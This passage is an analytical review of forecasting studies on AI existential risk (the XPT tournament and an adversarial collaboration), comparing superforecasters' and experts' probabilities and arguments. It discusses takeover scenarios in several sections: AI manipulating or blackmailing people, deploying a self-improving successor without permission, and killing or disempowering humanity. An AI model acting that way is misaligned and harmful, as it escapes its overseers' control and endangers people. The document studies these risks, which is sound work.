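For questions that would resolve in 2024 or 2030, the organisers set aside money for bonuses and used a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which people can expect their best score by reporting what they really believe. The Brier score has this property. Someone who thinks an event has probability *p* but reports *q* can expect a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

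This is lowest when q = p, so shading the answer up or down can only hurt.

Bonuses like these don't work for forecasts about 2100. The promise of $10 in 78 years won't make anyone think harder, and no one could collect it if humanity went extinct. Waiting for the outcome wouldn't do much to show which forecasts were better either, because if humanity survives the century, forecasts of 0.38% and 3% for extinction caused by AI will score almost equally well.

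The organisers instead used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts. On each long-run question, participants gave their own probability, then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would each say. The organisers could score those two predictions as soon as everyone had answered. The idea is that if a group weighs evidence carefully, the best way to guess its answer is to weigh the evidence carefully yourself. Karger warned that the choice of group matters, because someone guessing what a random New Yorker thinks about a difficult question might sensibly say 50% without learning anything about the question.

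Karger and his colleagues had tested reciprocal scoring on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that resolved soon. They offered one third no reward for accuracy, paid another third by how close their forecasts came to the truth, and paid the rest by how close their forecasts came to those of a group of superforecasters. The two rewarded groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unrewarded group. This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder. But it worked there because superforecasters are good at short-run questions. If superforecasters share a mistake about the next 80 years, the same scheme will reward people for repeating it.

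Under reciprocal scoring, the organisers rewarded only participants' predictions of other people's forecasts. The headline medians come from participants' own probabilities, which Karger describes as unincentivised, although Hadshar lists incentives among the things that set the XPT apart from expert surveys.

### What the two groups predicted

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The table gives the median probability that AI would cause each, according to 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

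| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| *Experts ÷ superforecasters* | 35 | 7 | 6 |
| AI extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| *Experts ÷ superforecasters* | 200 | 37 | 8 |

(At one point in his interview Karger gives the AI figures as 6% and 1%. Those are the medians for extinction from any cause.)

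The gap between the groups grows over time in percentage points but shrinks as a ratio. Karger thinks the better measure depends on the goal. Someone who multiplies the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do should care about the ratio, while someone who wants to keep the risk below a threshold such as 5% should care about the absolute level.

The superforecasters thought that nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but much less likely to cause extinction.

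| Cause, by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Other natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

The pathogen figures come from a survey held after the tournament, because the funders worried that a long public discussion of the subject might spread dangerous information.

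The ratio in the last column is far higher for AI than for nuclear war or pandemics. Superforecasters doubted that AI would kill a tenth of humanity, but they thought that if it did, it had a substantial chance of killing nearly everyone. The AI experts' ratio is 25%, not much higher than the superforecasters'. Dividing one median by another is a rough method, but it suggests that the groups disagreed mostly about whether an AI catastrophe would happen, and much less about how bad it would be.

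The experts and superforecasters gave almost the same probability of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, for which there is a long record. On nuclear war, however, the handful of nuclear experts put the probability of extinction at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%, and the ratio for AI was similar. Part of the gap on AI may therefore reflect a general difference in how the two groups think about disasters that people cause and that have no track record. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that participants who gave high figures for AI tended to give high figures for nuclear and biological risks. Karger says this could mean that some people are too pessimistic by temperament, or that they have a considered view of how fragile civilisation is, and he sees no way to tell which.

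### How much of the gap is about timing

The experts' median date for advanced AI was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that changes the world about as much. On that assumption, the superforecasters who responded raised their median for human extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%.

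The experts' figure was nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption of AGI by 2070 and six times with it, so different timelines explain only a small part of the disagreement. Most of it is about what happens once AGI exists, which is also what Good Judgment's superforecasters and Carlsmith disagreed about. The two panels of superforecasters look consistent with each other. On the same assumption, the XPT's superforecasters gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2200, and Good Judgment's gave a 6% chance of an outcome that included a drastic loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction.

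The AI experts also gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Many superforecasters evidently expected very capable AI to arrive and the world to absorb it gradually, with regulators keeping up. Still, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks.

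The participants who were best at reciprocal scoring, which meant predicting other people's forecasts, were also less worried. Among the top fifth, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, though the expert figure comes from only five people. These low numbers would deserve extra weight if skill at this task went with accuracy about the distant future, but nobody has shown that it does. Superforecasters beat experts at the task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them already knew. The two groups were equally good at predicting the experts.

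### Whether people can think in very small probabilities

Nearly all these figures lie in a range where, as Karger admits, researchers know little about how well people forecast. He and his colleagues also asked several hundred members of the public the extinction questions, and the results surprised them. At first the results looked reassuring, because the median answers of 2% for AI extinction by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause fell between the superforecasters' answers and the experts'.

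The researchers then went back to the same people and showed them the true probabilities of eight or ten unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning (about 1 in 300,000). With this list in view, people gave a median probability of 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause. The AI estimate had fallen by a factor of 600,000, although people had received no new information about AI.

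One explanation is that people use "2%" to mean "very unlikely". Karger mentions Lina Khan, then the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told interviewers that she was an optimist about the risk of human extinction from AI and put the chance at about 15%. A commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that people asked for percentages tend towards numbers between 1 and 99, while people asked for odds think of lotteries. The commenter wondered whether the experts' 3% might also be an artefact of asking for percentages.

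An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, thought that the format probably affected the tournament much less, because most of the experts had already settled on a view before they arrived and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. The commenter agreed but pointed out that the effect was a factor of 600,000, so even if the format moved superforecasters only a thousandth as much, their answers would still fall by a factor of 600. As of Karger's 2024 interview, his team hadn't yet run the experiment on superforecasters or experts.

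However, the public's second set of answers is no more reliable than the first. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from the list, and several people chose the new lowest figure. They may have meant only that extinction was less likely than anything else on the page. In the tournament, superforecasters and experts agreed on roughly 1 in 23,000 for extinction by natural causes. If that is anywhere near right, the public's 1 in 15 million for extinction from *all* causes must be far too low.

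Comparisons can also raise estimates. Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez, his interviewer, for the odds that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the odds for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. The survey is therefore a good reason to distrust the exact size of both medians for AI, but it doesn't show how to correct them. It gives less reason to distrust the comparison between the groups, since both answered in the same format, unless superforecasters handle that format much better than experts do.

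### Who counted as an AI expert

The 3% estimate for AI extinction is the median forecast of 29 people. Karger calls the whole expert panel a convenience sample, made up of people who met the organisers' standard and were willing to spend four months on the project. He concedes that the recruiting was ad hoc and that the experts were probably younger than most people would imagine. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Members of that movement have long worried about AI.

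One superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most wrote afterwards that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with. He met only a small fraction of the participants, so this is weak evidence about the panel. But it is consistent with selecting experts based on their publications about catastrophic risk, since such experts may know the arguments about AI takeover very well without ever having trained a model.

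It's harder to tell whether the selection raised or lowered the forecasts. People who already take a danger seriously are more likely to publish on it, which would raise the experts' median. But Karger points out that the most alarmed experts may have stayed away to spend their time reducing the risks, which would lower the median. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong about these risks, so those who did take part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. He is somewhat reassured that the experts' answers resemble those in earlier surveys. For future work, he prefers the approach of the research group AI Impacts, which asks everyone on a defined list of computer science authors, so that readers know whom the answers represent.

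The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their track records so far don't help readers choose between them.

### The arguments about AI

Each team wrote up the main arguments behind its members' forecasts, and Hadshar collected them. Much of the debate would have been familiar to Carlsmith's reviewers. Participants disagreed about whether AI safety could keep pace with advances in AI, and whether people would refuse to put AI in charge of critical systems or do so because it was more efficient. On timing, doubters thought that adding data and computing power might stop producing better AI, and that predictions of advanced AI had a poor record. Others answered that recent progress had been faster than forecasters expected.

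The most distinctive argument in the XPT was the doubters' point that killing everyone would be very hard logistically. Millions of people live in remote places, and an AI would gain little from the great effort of hunting them down. Worried participants replied that an AI could use many means, including engineered diseases, nuclear weapons, nanobots and attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once. In several of their scenarios, an AI kills people without intending to, by using up resources they need, cooling the planet for its own purposes, or fighting another AI with humans caught in between. These scenarios also answer the doubters' claim that AI systems won't have ill intent, since an indifferent system could do all of these things.

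The point about remote survivors is a good reason to give extinction a low probability, but it doesn't count against Carlsmith's Disempowerment premise, which could come true with eight billion people alive but powerless. A takeover that killed fewer than one person in ten wouldn't count as a catastrophe under the XPT's definition. The superforecasters' 0.38% and Carlsmith's 5% are therefore probabilities of different events, and the real disagreement between them is probably smaller than a factor of 13.

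### How little the debate changed

When they forecast alone, the AI experts gave a median probability of 6% for human extinction from AI by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.5%. By the end of the tournament, these medians had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, almost entirely because the experts lowered their forecasts, but their median was still about eight times that of the superforecasters.

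Karger puts little weight on even this movement. It passes the usual test of statistical significance only if one treats the forecasts as independent, which they weren't, because the participants had been talking to each other for months. The experts may also have responded to news about AI safety that summer. In addition, 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, which Karger calls a big problem for measuring changes of mind. He is less worried about the effect on the final medians, because those who stayed hardly changed their forecasts and he suspects that those who left wouldn't have changed theirs much either. That seems plausible, but nobody can check it because those who left stopped giving forecasts.

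In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed version of the results, the organisers (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) argue that the stalemate would be puzzling if participants were methodically updating on evidence. It makes more sense, they say, if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when events are unlikely to embarrass them. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

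The overestimate suggests that the most worried participants had misread the people they were arguing with. The pattern in their own forecasts is weaker evidence of bias, because someone who believes that AI becomes dangerous only after it passes some level of capability should expect fairly ordinary years followed by an extraordinary period. Karger makes nearly the same point when he says that a flat line and an exponential curve look alike near the start.

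### Whether the participants argued enough

Some participants said there was little debate. In the comments on the institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then often waiting more than a week for a response, by which time they had forgotten the details. Most of the dozen people on their team used anonymous usernames, and other people's notes often looked hastily written. Another participant kept wanting to set up calls because complex disagreements were too hard to work through in a comment thread. A third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. Elsewhere, a participant who found the tournament through a blog said that only about a third of their group took part, that one member believed an existential catastrophe could happen only if God decided to end the world, and that the discussion was barely better than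 ordinary internet talk.

Karger, who followed the exchanges as they happened, accepts part of this criticism. He says some exchanges were excellent and some were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In some unproductive ones, an expert would cite Ord's estimates and a superforecaster would ask why anyone should trust one philosopher. In better ones, someone changed their forecast after the other person pointed out a fact they had overlooked. In the tournament's defense, Karger says that it got more engagement from experts and superforecasters than any earlier study of these risks, and that a critic can always complain that people should have spent longer. If he ran it again, he would ask fewer questions and structure the debates more.

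The blogger Scott Alexander considered several reasons to discount the low estimates, partly because he put the probability of AI extinction at 33%. He rejected bad incentives and stupidity as explanations because both groups gave sensible and similar answers to questions with clear historical data. He also doubted that the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made the forecasts outdated. When the institute asked a few participants again in May 2023, most stood by their answers.

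Alexander found it more persuasive that many participants were new to the arguments about AI, and that even a clever person couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing many other questions. He drew on the account of the worried superforecaster, who had met people who thought that recent progress in AI was hype, or that machines would never understand cause and effect. The superforecaster had some success with one person who held the second view by pointing them to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, but suspected that this person had other objections the two of them never got to discuss. Even so, Alexander lowered his own estimate to between 20% and 25%.

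His explanation fits the tournament's format, which divided participants' attention among dozens of questions. But it can't fully explain the result, because the experts already knew the arguments about AI and still ended at 3%, far below Alexander. People who have studied those arguments for years are also a selected group, since anyone who found them unconvincing early on probably moved to another subject. If unfamiliarity was the main obstacle, superforecasters who worked on AI alone for much longer should have moved towards the experts, and the institute set out to test this in its next project.

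## The adversarial collaboration between concerned and skeptical forecasters

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who thought the risk was small to discuss AI risk for eight weeks. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters from the tournament. Their median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 barely changed, going from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

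### Who took part and what they did

Rosenberg and colleagues chose the skeptics from people who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, explained their forecasts well and seemed easy to work with. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy suggested the first names, then the organisers searched more widely, including at the research groups Rethink Priorities and Epoch. Several of the concerned participants also had strong public forecasting records, so both groups included forecasters and specialists.

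The participants forecast a narrower event than Carlsmith did. "Existential catastrophe" meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. Permanent loss of control to AI would not count by itself. At least one concerned participant lowered their forecast because they had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that would not meet the definition.

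The skeptics prepared by reading *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy about how AI could transform the world within decades. Most of the discussion took place on a private forum, where moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in when people became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. Moderators sat in on about 35 of these calls. Three sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind, the British research agency ARIA and Open Philanthropy were mainly for the skeptics.

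The organisers asked for three to ten hours of work a week and paid by the hour. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, the most they could be paid for, and the median concerned participant worked 31. Through the reading, the specialists and the extra hours, the skeptics were exposed to much more of the other side's case than the concerned group was, which makes it more striking that they finished with the same views they started with.

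### How far the estimates moved

| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one more raised an estimate only to correct a typing error. The skeptics' mean fell while their median rose, so it's hard to say they moved in either direction. The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by about five percentage points, of which the skeptics accounted for 0.02 of a point.

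Three of the six who became less worried cited the public and political response to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in research looked more feasible now that leading figures were publicly warning of the danger. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which their original model had mostly left out. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one was the participant who had moved probability to takeover, and one gave no reason.

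The skeptics' arguments therefore do not explain most of the five-point change. The discussion may have prompted someone to think about regulation, but news about how people would respond to AI did at least as much. In the recorded explanations, no one mentioned becoming more optimistic that alignment would be easy.

Small movements like these are common when scholars work with their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that their beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Some in the last group had made real progress by learning when each side's theory holds. But the participants had studies to learn from, whereas the AI forecasters had only each other's reasoning about events decades away. In *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, published in the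 peer-reviewed journal *Risk Analysis*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) described the project as an exploration of the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, whereas the subtitle of the 2024 report had used the phrase "potential and pitfalls".

### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the stalemate. The first, which critics of the tournament had favoured, was that people hadn't engaged properly with the other side. The researchers concluded that the project gave moderate evidence against this. Apart from the hours participants spent on the project, their main evidence is a final survey in which participants named the three best arguments for each side.

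The two groups gave fairly similar accounts of each side's arguments. Both said the skeptics argue that many unprecedented things would all have to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard, that the case for danger is mostly theoretical, and that people have a good chance of keeping control. Both said the concerned forecasters argue that AI is advancing quickly, that alignment is a hard technical problem, that instrumental convergence is likely, and that competition will make developers careless. The groups also agreed that past frequencies are a poor guide to something with no precedent.

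A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to *survive*, is missing from the skeptics' version of the list. Soares used this argument against Carlsmith's six premises. A skeptic who never took it in would have missed the main reply to the skeptics' favourite point, that extinction requires many steps. But Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant making the argument, so the skeptics may rarely have heard it.

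The concerned group's account of the skeptics' arguments has no separate entry for two points on the skeptics' own list: that there is too little evidence that AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people, and that 2100 is too soon. Some concerned participants did mention the second point elsewhere in the survey, and one called the delay while businesses absorb AI the most interesting and helpful point the skeptics had made. Still, Rosenberg and colleagues later found that these two subjects lay behind much of the disagreement, so it would have been reassuring to see them on both lists.

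Participants were reasonably happy with their opponents. Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied, while six of the concerned were satisfied and three were not. Some complained that the other side misunderstood their arguments or had its facts wrong. Listing an opponent's arguments also takes fairly little understanding, and Rosenberg and colleagues admit that deeper understanding might take longer. But 80 hours on the subject did not bring the superforecasters round, so anyone who still thinks enough time would change their minds has to say how much more they would need.

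### Expectations for the next few years

The second explanation was that the groups disagreed about 2100 only because they expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, they should agree about the risk once both assume the same thing has happened. The organisers therefore asked participants how likely various events were, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if each one occurred.

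The groups disagreed about the near future. For example, the concerned group's median probability that a government would require testing of AI models before deployment was 80%, and the skeptics' was 10%. But this disagreement didn't explain their larger dispute over existential catastrophe. Whether or not a government required testing, the concerned group's median probability of catastrophe was 21% and the skeptics' was 0.10%.

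A more dramatic event would not narrow the disagreement much either. One question described an AI that, without being asked, writes software better than itself at writing AI, then deploys it without permission. The concerned group gave this a 10% chance of happening by 2030, and the skeptics gave it 2%. If it happened, the concerned group would put the risk of existential catastrophe at 30% and the skeptics at 0.21%. That would be roughly double the skeptics' earlier estimate, but the concerned group's would still be more than 140 times higher. For a typical pair of opponents, one of the best questions anyone proposed would close only about 5% of the gap.

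Part of this is arithmetic. A consistent forecaster's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. A skeptic at 0.1% can therefore see at most a one in ten chance of ever rising to 1%, and at most a one in 200 chance of rising to 20%. If they thought either was more likely, their estimate should already be higher. A concerned forecaster at 20%, by contrast, could consistently expect, with a probability of nearly 80%, to end up agreeing with the skeptics, as long as the alternative was near-certainty of disaster. So however good its questions were, the project couldn't have found one that the skeptics *expected* to persuade them.

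Participants also considered events one at a time, and never said what they would think if several surprising things happened together, as would probably happen if the concerned group were right. Someone unmoved by any one of five warnings might be moved by all five together. The results rule out a single disagreement about 2030 as the explanation for the gap between the groups, but they leave open whether a combination of disagreements would explain more.

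### What happens after powerful AI arrives

The third explanation, different expectations about the longer term, fits the forecasts much better, though both groups thought AI would probably become very capable. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that "powerful AI" would arrive by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. The organisers defined powerful AI as AI that thinks better than humans in over 95% of the fields that matter to the economy, as judged by a panel of economists.

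After that, the two groups disagreed. Participants gave the year, if any, by which they expected AI to have displaced humans as the main force determining the future and to have as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven skeptics answered "never".

A gap of more than 300 years between AI that out-thinks people at nearly everything and AI that runs the world needs some explaining, and Rosenberg and colleagues called three of the skeptics to ask about it. They also went through the written forecasts. The skeptics' reasons were roughly these:

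- Even if AI can do 95% of mental work, the rest may include many of the most important tasks. Self-driving cars have taken so long for a similar reason.
- Physical skills may lag far behind mental ones, and a system needs them to gain control of physical resources.
- AI may run out of useful training data. Two skeptics said they would expect faster progress if AI could learn from sensory experience as humans do.
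- People may decide not to use powerful AI widely, or may find it too expensive. The skeptics gave this a 20.4% chance by 2100, against 4% from the concerned group.

Concerned participants answered that an AI doesn't need robots if it can get people to act for it by paying, persuading or blackmailing them, and that once AI can do research at a human level, it will speed up its own development. One skeptic responded to the general worry about speed by pointing out that people have often predicted the end of old technologies that then remained in use for generations.

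These are reasonable grounds for expecting a delay, but they don't justify a date as late as 2450. Systems better than humans at nearly all science and engineering could help solve the problems of robotics and the remaining 5% of tasks. A skeptic who expects a long delay has to believe that such help would make little difference for centuries, or that people would keep AI under control the whole time. Several skeptics held the second position, which is a respectable one. They imagined that AI would remain a tool like the internet, or that it would have its own goals but human institutions and other AI systems would keep it in check. Some expected humans and AI to merge gradually. The institute lists the gap in the skeptics' dates as something it would like to understand better.

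In Carlsmith's terms, the panel mostly accepted that very capable AI is coming. It was somewhat more doubtful that people would deploy it everywhere, and most doubtful that humanity would lose control this century. Good Judgment's superforecasters also doubted loss of control the most. However, some participants said that AI displacing humans might not be bad, so the dates can't be treated as forecasts of Carlsmith's Disempowerment premise.

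Forecasts of economic growth divided the groups even more cleanly. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the skeptics gave 2%. The highest forecast among the skeptics, 11.2%, was below the lowest in the concerned group, 15%. Participants disagreed about how such growth would affect the risk of an existential catastrophe. Ten thought it would make one more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Six of the eleven concerned participants took the optimistic view that people can only get that much useful work out of AI if they have learned to control it.

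### A thousand years of bad outcomes

The groups' forecasts are closest over a very long period. At one participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction caused by AI, a fall of at least half in the human population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
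| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of them in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

On these figures the concerned group sees a 40% chance that AI does something terrible in the next thousand years, and the skeptics see a 30% chance. (The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to nearly 40%, because medians of separate answers needn't be consistent with each other. On that reckoning the groups don't differ at all.)

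Rosenberg and colleagues say that the skeptics spread their probability more evenly over the thousand years than the concerned group did, but the skeptics also think the danger is greatest fairly soon. They give 12% to the 22nd century alone. They give 20% to the last period, which is more than 800 years long, so that averages about 2.4% a century. The skeptics don't expect AI to be harmless. One said that a 1% risk is high, and another that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

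The table may show less agreement than it appears to, because the two groups seem to have different disasters in mind. The concerned group's medians for the various kinds of extinction before 2100 add up to 15.5%, which is over 40% of their total for bad outcomes. The skeptics' add up to 0.06%, less than a hundredth of their total. More than half of the skeptics' total comes from a collapse in well-being caused by people misusing AI, which they thought more likely than the concerned group did (4% against 2%).

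| Kind of extinction, by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% | 600 |
| AI causes it unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
| People use AI to cause it | 0.5% | 0.03% | 17 |

The concerned and skeptical forecasters disagree least about scenarios in which a person wants everyone dead, and far more about those in which the AI itself must do the killing. Extending the deadline by 900 years narrows the gap, partly because it allows time for the slower course of events that the skeptics expect, and partly because the longer-range question counts a miserable but populated world the same as an empty one. The effect of the extra time shows that timing matters a lot, but the effect of the broader definition shows only that the two groups can agree on a broad enough description.

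### Whether AI would have a reason to kill everyone

The organisers also asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group said 32% and the skeptics said 1%. The groups therefore differed by a factor of 32 even when a few survivors in remote places would not affect the answer, so the argument that such people would survive, which impressed forecasters in the tournament, explains only some of the disagreement.

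The concerned group seems to think that a disaster causing mass death would become an existential catastrophe about 60% of the time, while the skeptics seem to think it would do so about 12% of the time. These figures come from dividing each group's final estimate for existential catastrophe by its estimate for mass death. Riley, one of the concerned participants (all names are aliases), explained the higher figure by arguing that a system misaligned enough to kill most people would probably not care about sparing the rest, who might be a threat, a nuisance, or in the way of its building projects.

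The rest of the gap depends largely on what goals AI systems will have. The skeptics granted that an AI could have dangerous goals, but they saw no strong reason to expect those rather than any of the countless others. Gus, a skeptic, put the chance that a superintelligent AI would aim for extinction at 15%, and thought some other skeptics would find that high. Such an AI might instead want to do pure mathematics, for example. Others argued that violence and deception take resources and are risky, so a clever system would usually find an easier way to get what it wants, and that a system trained on human writing would probably pick up human values.

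Blake, another skeptic, asked who in their right mind would try to drive cockroaches extinct. People kill the ones in their kitchens, but nobody hunts down every last one in the forest. This is a good argument against scenarios in which AI deliberately exterminates humans, but a much weaker one against the tournament's scenarios of unintended killing, which the concerned group kept returning to. People have wiped out plenty of species without any hostility toward them. Cockroaches also have the advantage of thriving alongside people, unlike most large mammals.

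Stella, on the concerned side, argued that a system with a modest goal could still have reasons to gather resources and avoid interference, and that it's hard to write constraints that prevent this. Even if most developers succeed, she argued, somebody will eventually build a system with an unlimited goal, and systems that are safe only because they can't do much won't be able to stop it. This is close to Lifland's point that every developer must avoid disaster, and the skeptics' remark that dangerous goals are a small share of all possible goals doesn't counter it. Aschenbrenner's point about rival AI systems keeping one another in check might counter it, provided that AI improves smoothly. Stella herself named this as one of the skeptics' best arguments.

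The forecasters had the same argument about goals that Garfinkel and Thorstad had with Carlsmith, and didn't get much further. Blake complained that it was hard to debate productively because the claims couldn't be checked by observation or mathematics. His group said theory showed that dangerous power-seeking was possible, but they would need demonstrations in real systems to be convinced it was likely.

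### Different worldviews, or different burdens of proof

That attitude to evidence is part of the fourth explanation, that the groups see the world differently in ways that go beyond AI. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans arrived. The researchers also found the concerned group more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, which the skeptics tended to distrust for predicting the future.

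Readers of the institute's summary argued about that last claim. One objected that it isn't a difference in worldview unless the concerned participants reason this way about most subjects. If they do it only for AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they're attached to. The project covered only AI, so its results can't show which is true, and the institute says it would like to know whether the difference shows up in other debates.

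Another reader thought the concerned group's long arguments could be explained without appealing to worldview or bias. Nobody has built a superintelligent AI, a cheap and easily copied technology that kills millions, or a supply chain so automated that it could run without people. A skeptic can therefore simply point to the historical record. Anyone who expects the future to break with that record has to explain why, which naturally takes several steps. On this account, the concerned group uses long arguments because its position requires them, not because it especially likes them.

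A third participant, a superforecaster from the earlier tournament, accepted this but said that a position isn't more credible because it is harder to defend. The superforecaster added that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if one fails to persuade careful people with good forecasting records, its supporters should doubt it, particularly when being right would make them some of the most important people in history. One of the concerned participants replied that those records were for geopolitical questions that resolve within months, and that several members of the concerned group had done at least as well on such questions. Others pointed out that the institute had picked these skeptics for their skepticism.

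The second reader most convincingly explains why the two groups argue differently, and the superforecaster is right that this explanation doesn't make the long argument more reliable. But both accept too readily that only one side has a long argument. The skeptics' main point was that extinction requires a series of things to go wrong, and this reasoning also relies on a theory with many steps and on the forecaster's ability to judge each one. The concerned group starts from quite a short argument. The superforecaster said that he found "creating a new class of agents more powerful than us" more worrying than anything complicated, and he called this a kind of base-rate argument, from the history of colonialism and empire.

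The two groups can be seen as disagreeing less about whether to trust precedent than about which precedent to use. The skeptics' precedent is that new technologies have never killed everyone, while the concerned group's is that newly dominant species have killed off many others. Both are weak analogies for AI, since no earlier technology made plans and no earlier species was designed by the one it replaced. Facts can still shift this disagreement a little. One concerned participant became less worried after looking again at how many species died out after humans appeared.

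The groups also disagreed about whom to trust. Each would learn a good deal if peers it respected changed their minds, but most of the skeptics who answered said their forecasts wouldn't move at all if several well-known alignment researchers became much less worried. Gus explained that those researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so if they couldn't convince him now, he saw no reason to follow them later. Rosenberg and colleagues can't rule out conformity, but they think people learn from their peers mainly because they trust those peers to have noticed something new.

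### Two later attempts to find common ground or change minds

In November 2025, two groups of writers with opposed views on AI published a joint article about what they agreed on. One group had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman within a few years. That group included Kokotajlo and Lifland, the two most worried of Carlsmith's reviewers after Soares. The other group was Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the world over decades, much as electricity did. The two groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built what they called strong AGI, that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon, and that nobody had yet solved alignment.

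This looks a lot like the position of the skeptics, who gave powerful AI a 90% chance but didn't expect it to displace humans from first place until 2450. In both cases, the opponents can agree that AI will be very capable, and much of their disagreement is about when it will cross some further threshold. But the writers were looking for statements they could all sign, which is much easier than agreeing on a probability. The forecasters also agreed on many statements, yet their probabilities of extinction still differed by more than a factor of 100.

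A public event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, took place at Harvard University in March 2026. It consisted of a talk, a conversation between two sides, and audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the results of identical surveys taken before and after the event. Among the 89 people who completed both, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 70% afterwards, and 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a priority.

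That is three and a half times the final estimate of the institute's *concerned* group, but the audience was answering a different question. The survey asked what would happen if AI development went ahead unimpeded, whereas the forecasters had to allow for regulation and other attempts to prevent disaster, which had made some of them less worried. The survey also counted severe disempowerment, which the institute's definition left out. And people who choose to attend a talk about a book with that title are probably already more worried than most.

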